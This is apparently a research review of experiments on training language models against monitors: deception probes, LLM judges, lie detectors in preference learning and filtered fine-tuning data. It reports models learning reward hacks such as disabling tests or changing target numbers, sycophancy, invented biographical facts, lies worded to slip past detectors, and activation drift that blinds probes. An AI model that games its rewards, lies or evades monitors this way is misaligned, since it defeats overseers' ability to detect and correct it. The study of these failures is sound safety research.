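The next table applies this to the deception probe. It also uses the break-even condition to estimate how much more a hack earns than an honest attempt after penalties, at a solve rate of 35%. Without a monitor, the difference is 1.95.

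| Probe threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Penalty | Estimated dominance | Hack's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 3 | 0.02 | 1.58 |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 3 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 6 | 0.52 | −0.53 |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 3 | 1.08 | 0.50 |

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold and the form of the intervention. Across these settings, higher dominance was associated with fewer runs that hacked or degenerated (correlation −0.65). Penalties with a low weight or low recall did not suppress hacking. In those runs the model did not have to adapt first, because hacking still earned a high reward despite an occasional penalty, as the first two rows of the table would suggest.

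Higher dominance also went with more drift, but the correlation was only −0.24 (drift values are negative, so a negative correlation means more drift). Dominance thus accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift. The evidence that stronger penalties suppress hacking is fairly good, while the evidence that they cause more adaptation is statistically significant but weak. It also comes only from probes, because the judges raised so few false alarms that their dominance never exceeded 0.15, a range too narrow to analyse.

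The worst results came from penalties proportional to the probe's score. At double weight (a penalty of up to 6), 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers that the probe did not flag. The average penalty at this setting was close to the reward for a correct solution, so the model could gain almost as much by lowering the probe's score as by solving problems. Drift in the runs that collapsed against probes averaged −0.62, more than twice the figure for the plain penalty. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed like this, and two of those had a different cause.

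Dominance reflects how much pressure the monitor puts on innocent answers more than how well it deters hacks. A monitor that caught every hack and never raised a false alarm would have a dominance near zero in the first twenty steps, yet a penalty based on it would suppress hacking completely. Dominance tracks suppression in these experiments because lowering a probe's threshold raises both recall and false alarms.

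### Filtering as a way to avoid drift

When Wong and colleagues filtered out answers the probe flagged instead of penalising them, the activations did not drift. Some of these runs still ended in hacking, because the model moved to hacks that the probe had never been good at catching. When judges were used as monitors, filtering worked no better than a penalty.

Problems the model can't solve are a likely reason for the difference in drift. When every answer in a group is wrong but none is a hack, a penalty still pushes the model away from the flagged answers. The probe's false alarms follow patterns, so the model learns to avoid what triggers the probe. A filter drops the flagged answers, and the rest have equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common on a hard dataset, so a penalty trains the model against the probe from the first step, long before any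 hacks appear.

As the formula at the start of this section shows, a filter still favours hacks that go unflagged, which fits what happened to the answers in the filtered runs. The main benefit of filtering with a probe is that it preserves the activations the probe reads. A judge doesn't read activations, so filtering loses that benefit, and it never pushes the model away from hacking. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend filtering for probes but don't extend the advice to judges.

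### Medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues then tested their conclusions in two other environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to raise recall and replaced hard training examples with easier ones. When the monitor was a probe, they also replaced the penalty with filtering. When it was a judge, they also switched to a more capable model.

In the medical chat task, the model answers patients' questions from an online health forum. Each one ends with a leading question that suggests a diagnosis, which is right half the time. The reward is 1 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong, so always agreeing with the patient would earn 0.75 on average. The untrained model is right 25% of the time on the standard training questions and 56% of the time on the easier set, so easier questions greatly reduce the benefit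 of sycophancy without removing it.

Penalties from the original probe did not reduce sycophancy, and those from the original judge reduced it somewhat. Wong and colleagues report that with the changes, both methods brought it down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Compared with unmonitored training, the probe version lowered the rate by 22.4 percentage points and reduced correct answers by 1.2 points. The judge version lowered the rate by 23.2 points with no loss of correct answers. The probe's new threshold raised recall from 18% to 75%, but also raised the false positive rate from 10% to 48%, so the filter would have dropped almost half of the innocent answers as well, though training evidently worked without them here.

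In the biography task, the model writes one paragraph about a famous person. The reward adds up three scores between 0 and 1, for the number of factual claims, the share of them that Wikipedia supports, and the quality of the writing. The loophole is that the number of claims counts double. Training without a monitor led the model to fill its paragraphs with invented facts:

| | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
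|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Unmonitored | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Original judge, penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge, penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Original probe, penalty | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe, filter | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge eliminated hacking, reducing it by 86.2 percentage points, but correctness stayed below that of the model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues undid the changes one at a time and found that the lower threshold and the more capable judge were essential.

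The probe failed even after the changes, reducing hacking by only 9 points. Before training, it caught 68% of hacks with a false positive rate of 32%. When hacking emerged during training, it caught only about 30% of hacks. If the false positive rate had not changed, the probe was by then no more likely to flag an invented biography than an honest one. Filtering and the easier dataset made the result slightly worse here, so the advice to filter with probes holds in only one of the two new environments.

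Wong and colleagues set the monitors' thresholds using labelled hacks from the same environments, which a developer who doesn't yet know what the hack will look like can't do. Watching how often the monitor fires in the first few steps might be a partial substitute. Wong and colleagues have also made their claims more modest. Their earlier abstract for the machine learning conference ICML reported cutting hacking rates from 70–100% to 0%, whereas the November version says that some interventions reach the hacking rate from before training.

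### Why penalties looked better in 2025

The earlier experiments in *Steering RL Training* seem to show the opposite, since penalties beat filtering with both a probe and a judge. Three of the six filtered runs with these monitors ended in hacking, but none of the six penalised runs did. In the runs with the probe penalty, the model produced at most three hacks in about 51,000 episodes.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
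|---|---|---|
| Seeds per setting | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Probe's training data | Hacks from the same coding task | Deception data unrelated to coding |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, yes or no | Qwen3 235B, score with a threshold |
| Judge's recall | About 85–95% during training | 67% before training |

The number of seeds explains part of the contrast. If the method made no difference, three outbreaks in twelve runs would all occur under the same method about 18% of the time. Run length matters too, since a penalty that only delayed hacking past step 200 would have counted as a success in 2025.

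The monitors probably explain more. The penalised probe runs contained almost no hacks, so the probe's 80% accuracy implies that it flagged about one innocent answer in five. The judge was right only about half the time despite its high recall, so it must have flagged roughly half of the innocent answers. By the same estimate as before, dominance was about 0.5 for the probe and 1.4 for the judge, compared with about 0.3 and 0.1 for the plain penalties of 2026. The 2025 penalties were therefore strong ones, and strong penalties also suppressed hacking in 2026. The closest match in the later work, the probe trained on hacks from the coding task, also worked as a penalty.

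The two studies' results on hacking are largely consistent. A strong penalty from a monitor with high recall usually prevents it, and a filter often doesn't. The 2026 study also found a drawback that *Steering RL Training* did not measure, which is drift in the model's activations. The successful probe penalties of 2025 may have damaged the probe too, since a similar probe got worse in 2026 whenever the seeds were new. Whether a developer should prefer filtering depends on what the probe is for. If the developer needs it only to prevent hacking during this training run, a strong penalty looks better. If the developer also needs it to examine the finished model, filtering has an advantage that the rate of hacking doesn't measure.

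### The dispute over training against monitors

The argument about that second use is older than these experiments. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalising a reasoning model when a monitor flagged its written reasoning reduced cheating. But the model still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero.

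*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes several people who think that training against a monitor destroys a check the developer needs. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against a monitor "the most forbidden technique". He says developers should train only on the model's final output, and never on the methods they use to find out how the model arrived at it, because they need those methods to notice misbehaviour.

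Bronson Schoen argues in a comment that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning behind it, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing further back to check. If the monitor then reports no problem, the model may only have become harder to read. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any such method that seems useful unless somebody has already shown that it does harm, and he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

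On the other reading, training against a monitor is ordinary reward design. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both coding studies, argues that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Human raters and preference models are monitors too, and developers train against them all the time. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations, and thinks experiments should settle the question. He also objects to treating interpretability as a single tool that either survives or breaks, since other methods may still work on a model that has adapted to one probe.

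Nanda thinks some ways of training against a probe are riskier than others. A developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably still train a fresh one afterwards. Retraining the probe every hundred steps would make it more effective during training, but might leave a model that no probe can read.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a middle position. Like *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, it proposes training against some monitors and keeping others for evaluation. It says that penalising detected misbehaviour is "pretty likely to teach hard-to-detect misbehavior", and that it isn't obvious whether filtering is better or worse. The post is more favourable to training against reward hacking than against scheming, because a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it at all.

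The evidence from the coding experiments is mixed. Probes that read layers far from the penalised one showed little or no negative drift, which supports Nanda's point that one broken probe doesn't mean that all of them are broken. But three judge models that played no part in training lost much of their accuracy, which supports the worry that other monitors can fail too. The run without any hacking may be the most worrying case for anyone who hopes to manage the risk by watching the outputs, because the probe lost almost half its recall and the outputs gave no sign of it.

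Evidence from much larger models is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that the company accidentally graded written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in some of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite a policy against doing so. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy because it expects that enough pressure of this kind would eventually do damage.

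In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agrees, judging that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and a general score for readability stayed about the same. Both tests would detect a large effect but could miss a narrow one. Graders could see the reasoning in about 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those episodes and lost reward only there, it might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed readable. That would be about 15 episodes in a million, but the training may be so large that even this small fraction exceeds the amount in most published experiments.

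These accidents put weak, incidental pressure on the reasoning and did not deliberately penalise misbehaviour. They suggest that a little training on the reasoning doesn't ruin it for monitoring, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of the strong penalties that suppressed hacking in the coding task.

Developers could settle some of the disagreement during a training run. They can save a set of known hacks and pass it through the current model every so often, much as Wong and colleagues did before and after the run without hacking. This detects drift but not new kinds of hack, because the saved examples never change. To find those, developers still need people to check a random sample of recent episodes.

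## Lie detectors in preference training: how much recall is enough

The coding experiments used only a few monitors, which differed in several ways at once, so they can't show how much recall a penalty needs. Cundy and Gleave (2025) come closer in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used the same lie detector in all their main experiments and varied its recall by moving the threshold.

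Cundy and Gleave study preference training, in which labellers choose the better of two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. Labellers may unknowingly prefer lies. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) explains that a deceptive answer can claim to have solved a problem that the model can't solve. An expert could find the lie, but reading one long coding transcript closely might cost thousands of dollars. Cundy and Gleave therefore use a lie detector to choose which answers an expert reads.

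### From flags to labels

The paper's dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 simulated conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, an entertainment app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that app usage rose by 12%.

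The detector is a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the dataset, using the true labels, and ran it on the conversations set aside for preference training. Flagged answers go to a simulated expert, who strongly prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap labeller, who prefers lies. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

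These rewards determine how often the labels favour the truthful answer in each pair:

$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}{e^{R_{\text{truth}}} + e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}$$

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth in 73% of pairs, while a detected lie beats it in 12%. A reward model, a language model that scores answers, learns from these labels to score the preferred answers higher. GRPO then trains the final model on those scores. The detector affects training only through the labels, whereas Wong and colleagues used probes directly as penalties.

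### The break-even recall

If the detector missed lies at random, a lie would earn 2 with probability $1-t$ and −1 with probability $t$, where $t$ is recall. Its average reward would be

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

The truth earns a reward of 1, so honesty would earn more on average than lying if recall were above one third. This is the earlier break-even condition, with lying earning 1 more than the truth before a penalty of 3. The false positive rate doesn't affect the threshold because an expert who reviews a truthful answer still gives it 1, so a false alarm costs money but doesn't reduce the reward.

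Calculating from the labels gives a slightly higher figure. At recall $t$, lies win on average a share $0.73 - 0.61t$ of the pairs, which falls below half when recall exceeds about 38%. Above that recall, a reward model that couldn't distinguish missed lies from caught ones would score the truth higher than lies.

A filter would probably do much worse here, though Cundy and Gleave didn't test one. Dropping every pair with a flagged lie would leave mostly pairs in which the lie went undetected, and the lie is labelled as preferred in 73% of those. The remaining labels would favour lying at any recall below 100%, because only the flagged pairs, as a group, train the reward model to score truthful responses higher.

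### What the trained models did

The trained models needed far more recall than one third. With GRPO, they lied in over 85% of their answers when recall was below about 70%, and then became mostly honest over a narrow range. The paper puts the change at slightly different points between 60% and 75%. The table compares three of the trained models with the labels behind them, using the formula above for the middle column:

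| Training method | Detector's recall | Pairs in which the lie wins | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The last column is based on 100 test questions per model, so a difference of a few points means little. But sampling noise can't explain the first row, where the model learned to lie almost every time even though the labels favoured the truth in most pairs.

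The likely explanation is that the detector's misses share features that the model can learn. Cundy and Gleave didn't test this by comparing their detector with one that misses lies at random, but several of their results support it. If the misses at 57% recall had been random, the detector would have caught 57% of the trained model's lies, but it caught almost none. They also fooled the detector by manually writing a lie with words such as "unfortunately" that are common in truthful answers. The detector gave this lie a 7% probability of being deceptive, compared with over 99.9% for the original lie.

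The reward model had also partly learned which lies the detector would miss. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second reward model on the exact rewards instead of the preference labels. At a recall of around 60%, it correctly classified about 80% of caught lies as caught and 70% of missed lies as missed. If the misses had no pattern, these two figures could total at most about 100%, unless the reward model had memorised individual examples.

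This moves the break-even point. At a recall of 60%, the detector catches 60 of 100 lies and misses 40. If all the caught lies that the reward model fails to identify look to it like missed ones, it treats 28 of the missed lies and 12 of the caught ones as missed. Only 30% of these 40 lies were caught, so their average reward is 2 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, slightly more than for the truth, and a model that can produce this kind of lie does better by lying.

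At 90% recall, the same ability to tell the lies apart would give a group of 7 missed lies and 18 caught ones, with an average reward of about −0.2. The break-even recall for this group is 64%, almost twice the figure for random misses. Models trained with this reward model became honest only above about 75% recall. The calculated 64% may be too low because GRPO can also search for the lies that the reward model scores highest.

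With high recall, an undetected lie therefore still earns a reward of 2, but such lies are so rare in the labelled data that the reward model has trouble learning to recognise them. With 58,500 training pairs, a detector with 57% recall misses about 25,000 lies, and one with 95% recall misses about 2,900. The forum version of *Avoiding AI Deception*, the researchers' summary of the study, gives this explanation but adds that it is probably incomplete.

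If this is even partly right, the required recall depends on how well the reward model learns. In the paper's comparison, the required recall was about 60% for the ordinary reward model, which had only the preference labels, and 75% for the one trained on exact rewards. A more capable reward model might need fewer examples to learn the detector's weaknesses, so a developer who relied on a threshold from an 8-billion-parameter model could end up with a dishonest model.

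Having experts check a random sample of answers would avoid the problem. The misses would then be random too, so a recall of somewhat over one third would be enough. For 120,000 answers, that means 40,000 to 45,000 checks. In the main experiment, where half the answers are lies, the detector at 80% recall sends more answers than that to experts, and Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that it has no clear advantage over random checks. If only 10% of answers were lies, they calculate, a cheaper detector would need about 18,000 expert labels, including those used to train it. The same number of random checks would catch only 15% of lies, too few to deter lying.

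### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

The third row of the table comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. In its basic form, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Training never samples new answers, so DPO is off-policy.

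DPO models gradually became more deceptive as recall fell. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), they never lied in more than 65% of answers, and on average they lied half as often as GRPO models. Their lying rates also stayed much closer than GRPO's to the share of pairs in which labellers preferred the lie. The DPO models seem to have learned roughly how often labellers prefer lies, but little about which lies they prefer.

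A fixed dataset makes the second lesson hard to learn because each question comes with only one lie. If that lie wins, the reason might be its wording, its subject or chance, and training has no other wording to compare it with. GRPO samples eight answers to each question, so training can compare different wordings of the same lie and reinforce the one that scores higher. Over 150,000 episodes, the model can find evasive wordings that aren't in the dataset.

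The comparison doesn't completely isolate this effect, because GRPO also adds a reward model whose mistakes the model can exploit. Cundy and Gleave note that DPO, which is off-policy, usually performs worse than on-policy methods on ordinary tasks. The lack of exploration that keeps a model from finding undetected lies may also keep it from finding better honest answers.

### What KL regularisation did

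GRPO in this study maximises the reward model's score minus a charge for moving away from a reference model:

$$J = R - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference model, Llama after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, seldom lied. At about 68% recall, raising the regularisation strength $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of lies from as much as 95% to about 25%. At about 91% recall, $\beta$ made much less difference. DPO models trained at around 90% recall lied in fewer than 10% of answers at every regularisation strength.

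$\beta$ matters so much at the lower recall because, in the ideal solution to this objective, a reward difference of $\Delta r$ multiplies the reference model's odds of giving one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r / \beta}$. Suppose the reference model tells an undetected lie 5% of the time, and the reward model scores such a lie 1 point above the truth. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise about sevenfold and the trained model lies 28% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in these experiments, the odds rise about 22,000-fold and the model almost always lies. At 91% recall, the reward model rarely scores missed lies above the truth, so even weak regularisation leaves the model honest.

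Very weak regularisation also ruined the writing. At $\beta = 0.001$ and the lower recall, every answer started with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and added a few phrases from the conversation. A developer would notice this at once, but at the default setting the deceptive answers were varied and fluent.

Strong regularisation works here because the reference model is honest, but it would preserve dishonesty just as well if the reference model were dishonest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that strong regularisation would be practical in the largest training runs, where developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of $\beta$.

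### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted $\beta$ during training so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model.

At 99% recall, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. This decline with size was clear for Llama at recalls of 80% and above. At lower recalls, it was only marginally significant and depended on a single run of the 405-billion-parameter model.

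At recalls of 80% and below, the larger reward models were better at picking out undetected lies and scoring them above the truth, so the results don't show that larger models are worse at learning to evade a detector. But larger models also started out more honest. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often because they invented facts, and the largest did so less than 20% of the time. In a regression, the reference model's dishonesty and the reward model's preference for undetected lies predicted the final deception rate about equally well. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that as models grew, their greater initial honesty outweighed the reward models' stronger preference for undetected lies, but they caution that the analysis is observational.

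Deception also fell more gradually as recall rose, without the earlier sharp change near 70%. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute this mainly to controlling KL differently and to training the reward model for two passes over the data instead of four.

They also used a stricter definition of deception. Cundy and Gleave counted answers that contradict the facts in the conversation, while the new definition also covers misleading omissions. In one case, a museum curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala, and the model describes the preparations without mentioning that a prized vase is probably a counterfeit. For one model trained at 70% recall, the new instructions to the judge raised the measured deception rate from 57.5% to 74%. A person reviewed the 33 answers whose verdicts differed between the old and new instructions, and agreed with the new verdict on 28. The first study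 may therefore have undercounted lies, and developers can't apply its 70% figure to another setup.

### When the data changes

Both studies mostly trained the detector on the same kind of conversation that it later classified. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried detectors trained on other datasets. At 90% recall, the original detector flagged 0.3% of truthful Llama answers and 1.9% of truthful Qwen answers, while those trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on text by other models and then applied to the model's own answers. At high recall, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

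These detectors did not make the trained models much more deceptive, because the comparison holds recall fixed and a false alarm only sends a truthful answer to an expert. But if experts must read half of all truthful answers, the method saves very little. Setting the threshold for 90% recall also requires labelled lies from the new task, a difficulty shared by Wong and colleagues' monitors.

A cheaper version of the method leaves the experts out and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it is truthful. False alarms then lower the average reward for honesty to $1 - 2f$, so with random errors honesty wins when

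$$3t - 2f > 1$$

This allows many false alarms if recall is high. With 99% recall and a 50% false positive rate, the left-hand side is 1.97. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested almost exactly this case with the smaller Llama model, which lied about as often as with expert review. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, deception had risen again at recalls above 90%, possibly because false alarms gave the reward model more information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce this rise.

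Recall may be much lower on the lies that matter, those a model tells without being instructed to. To collect lies in the models' own words, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually had to instruct the models to deceive, but some answers were deceptive without any instruction. The detector flagged only 9% of these spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2% from the 70-billion one. Both figures are far below one third, so training would reward lying even if the misses were random. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard the low rates as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies were subtle and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did.

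Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did You Lie?*, found a similar drop with more deliberate lies. They trained 13 models to conceal something that the models' written reasoning showed they knew. Some, for example, used a guess about the user's gender to shape their answers but denied it when asked. Three detectors that don't read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so the gap between recall and the false positive rate fell from 0.62–0.70 to 0–0.30.

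### What the simulated labellers leave out

In both preference-training studies, the labels depend only on whether an answer is truthful and whether the detector flagged it. Real labellers also care whether an answer is useful, and Cundy and Gleave say the reason to employ cheap labellers is that they can tell better honest answers from worse ones. The experiments don't measure answer quality, so they can't show whether the penalty makes honest answers less helpful, the way some penalties made code worse in the coding task. Every comparison also pairs a lie with the truth, whereas many real pairs would contain two honest answers or two lies.

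The cheap labeller prefers every undetected lie with the same 73% probability, however clumsy the lie is. If that probability were 60%, the break-even recall for random misses would fall from 38% to 21%, and if it were 90%, it would rise to 51%. Real labellers would probably reject clumsy lies and accept persuasive ones, so training would favour lies that get past both the labeller and the detector.

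The simulated expert also makes only random errors, choosing the lie in 12% of the pairs where the detector flags it. A real expert may consistently miss certain kinds of lie, such as false claims about subjects outside their field. Raising the detector's recall would not help with those lies, because the expert would approve them even when they were flagged.

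## What remains after every flagged example is correctly removed

Even if a monitor flags only examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, and the developer deletes everything it flags, the model can still learn the behaviour from the remaining data. The monitor may have missed some bad examples, and some examples that don't contain the behaviour may still teach it. A monitor with higher recall would miss fewer bad examples, but even a perfect monitor would leave the examples that don't contain the behaviour in the data.

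These two problems are easiest to tell apart in supervised fine-tuning, because the dataset is fixed and researchers can count what a filter leaves behind.

### How few bad examples are enough

If a share $h$ of a dataset is bad and the monitor has recall $t$ with no false flags, the share that is still bad after filtering is

$$h' = \frac{h(1-t)}{1-ht}$$

| Recall | Bad share left, starting from 50% | Bad share left, starting from 10% |
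|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Even 1% of hacks in fine-tuning data can be too much if reinforcement learning follows. In the Countdown-Code fine-tuning data, about 187 of 15,599 solutions (1.2%) were hacks, even though the data had been filtered. Khalifa and colleagues kept every o4-mini solution that passed the tests the model returned, which is a common way to clean generated data. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer, and the filter kept those solutions because they passed, while removing honest attempts that failed.

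After fine-tuning on this data, the models still hacked at a rate near zero, so a developer testing them then would have found almost nothing wrong. The hacking emerged during the reinforcement learning that followed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, ended up hacking on 85% of problems with ordinary sampling and 96% when it always chose the most probable token. By contrast, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

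To find out whether the resistant models had simply seen too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built smaller datasets of exactly 2,000 solutions and varied only the share of hacks. These are the approximate hacking rates that three small models reached during reinforcement learning:

| Model | 5% hacks in the data | 10% or 20% hacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
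| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Llama-3.2-3B did not learn to hack when trained on 187 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but it did when trained on 100 hacks among 2,000. The share of hacks therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least for small models. The comparison is rough, because the larger dataset also meant more training on the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their fixed-size datasets. They note that it differs from earlier work on deliberately poisoned data, where a roughly constant number of bad examples was enough regardless of dataset size.

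If the effect depends on the share of hacks in the training data, a developer can dilute the hacks a filter misses by adding clean data. But to cut that share from 50% to 1.2% by filtering alone, a monitor must catch 98.8% of the hacks, and 1.2% was already too much for some of these models.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, although the loophole was still open and nothing penalised its use. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other intervention they tried. They could find every hack with simple arithmetic, and they only had to run the check once. Most tasks have no such check. Cleaning the data also can't stop a model from discovering a hack by itself, as two of the eight models did without any fine-tuning.

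The leaked examples may also teach a particular way to cheat. Nearly all the hacks by the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach and never touched the test file. These are different models, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason their hacks differed.

### A filter that catches one hack in five

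Far more hacks got past the monitor in the Qwen3-32B experiment on command-line tasks, the one described earlier that used negative weights. The monitor caught only a fifth of the hacks, so about 44% of the filtered data still contained them.

The data came from Terminal Wrench, a collection of 331 tasks whose graders can be exploited. Its creators collected the hacks by prompting stronger models to act as authorised testers and pass the grader without doing the work. Ward and colleagues deleted this prompt from the training records, so Qwen3-32B was trained on episodes in which a model cheated for no stated reason. They used 232 tasks for training and the other 99 for testing. A language-model judge decided which test episodes were hacks.

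With ordinary prompts, perfect filtering, which removed all the hacks, kept hacking below about 5% of the tasks, and so did negative weights. Filtering out only the fifth of the hacks that were flagged did not keep it that low.

Ward and colleagues then repeated the test with the prompt that asks for hacking. The perfectly filtered model hacked on about 30% of the tasks, the same as Qwen3-32B before this training. With 99 tasks and one training run, the 30% figure is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Filtering doesn't train a model to avoid hacks, so any tendency it started with can survive.

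Whether 30% is a bad result depends on what the developer wants. Ward and colleagues point out that a model which refuses to hack when told to is failing to follow instructions. 30% may even be too low if the developer wants a grader tested, but if the behaviour should never occur, no matter who asks for it, perfect filtering would still leave a lot of work to do.

A low rate of a behaviour under ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a filter has kept it out. Ward and colleagues trained one control model on all the data, hacks included, then removed one of the two sets of parameters they had added for training. The model hacked on fewer than about 5% of the tasks with ordinary prompts, but on roughly 80% when asked to hack with the same prompt as before. Gradient routing, the method this model was a control for, brought the prompted rate to zero.

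The models that were told to cheat sometimes solved the task honestly anyway, and Ward and colleagues left those episodes out of the training data too. This gave perfect filtering an advantage that a developer might not have, because a filter that looks only for hacks would have kept those episodes.

### Honest answers from a model told to cheat

In 2025, researchers tested what models learn from such answers. They used short coding problems that came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, which counted as a hack. With a system prompt to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini hacked 28% of the time.

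To get only honest answers, the researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected ones that weren't hacks, used a language-model judge to remove any remaining hacks, and then checked the data by hand. This left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, once with the original system prompt and once without it.

Training on honest answers reduced hacking when the prompt that asked for hacking was kept. When the prompt was removed, the same training increased hacking on new problems of the same kind, even though every final answer in the data was honest. The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on a dataset made up entirely of hacks. As one reader objected, this comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the ordinary training kept the prompt, and a model trained that way may learn to hack only when told to.

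The likely cause is the reasoning before each answer. It mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one example, the problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 as 20. The reasoning pointed out the mistake and discussed adding a condition to get around it, but the final program was correct. This reasoning was a response to an instruction in the system prompt, so training on it without the prompt teaches the model to think about getting past the tests even when nobody has mentioned doing so.

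Developers sometimes deliberately generate answers with a carefully written prompt and then train on the answers without it, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were always there. Here the same procedure carried over some of the effect of a bad prompt, and filtering the answers didn't prevent it.

The effect depended on how much the model hacked to begin with. The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. Without the prompt, GPT-4o hacked more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. In every case, though, leaving out the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The reasoning in the answers seems to make hacking more likely, while the endings seem to make it less likely. A model that already thinks about hacking probably has more to learn from the endings.

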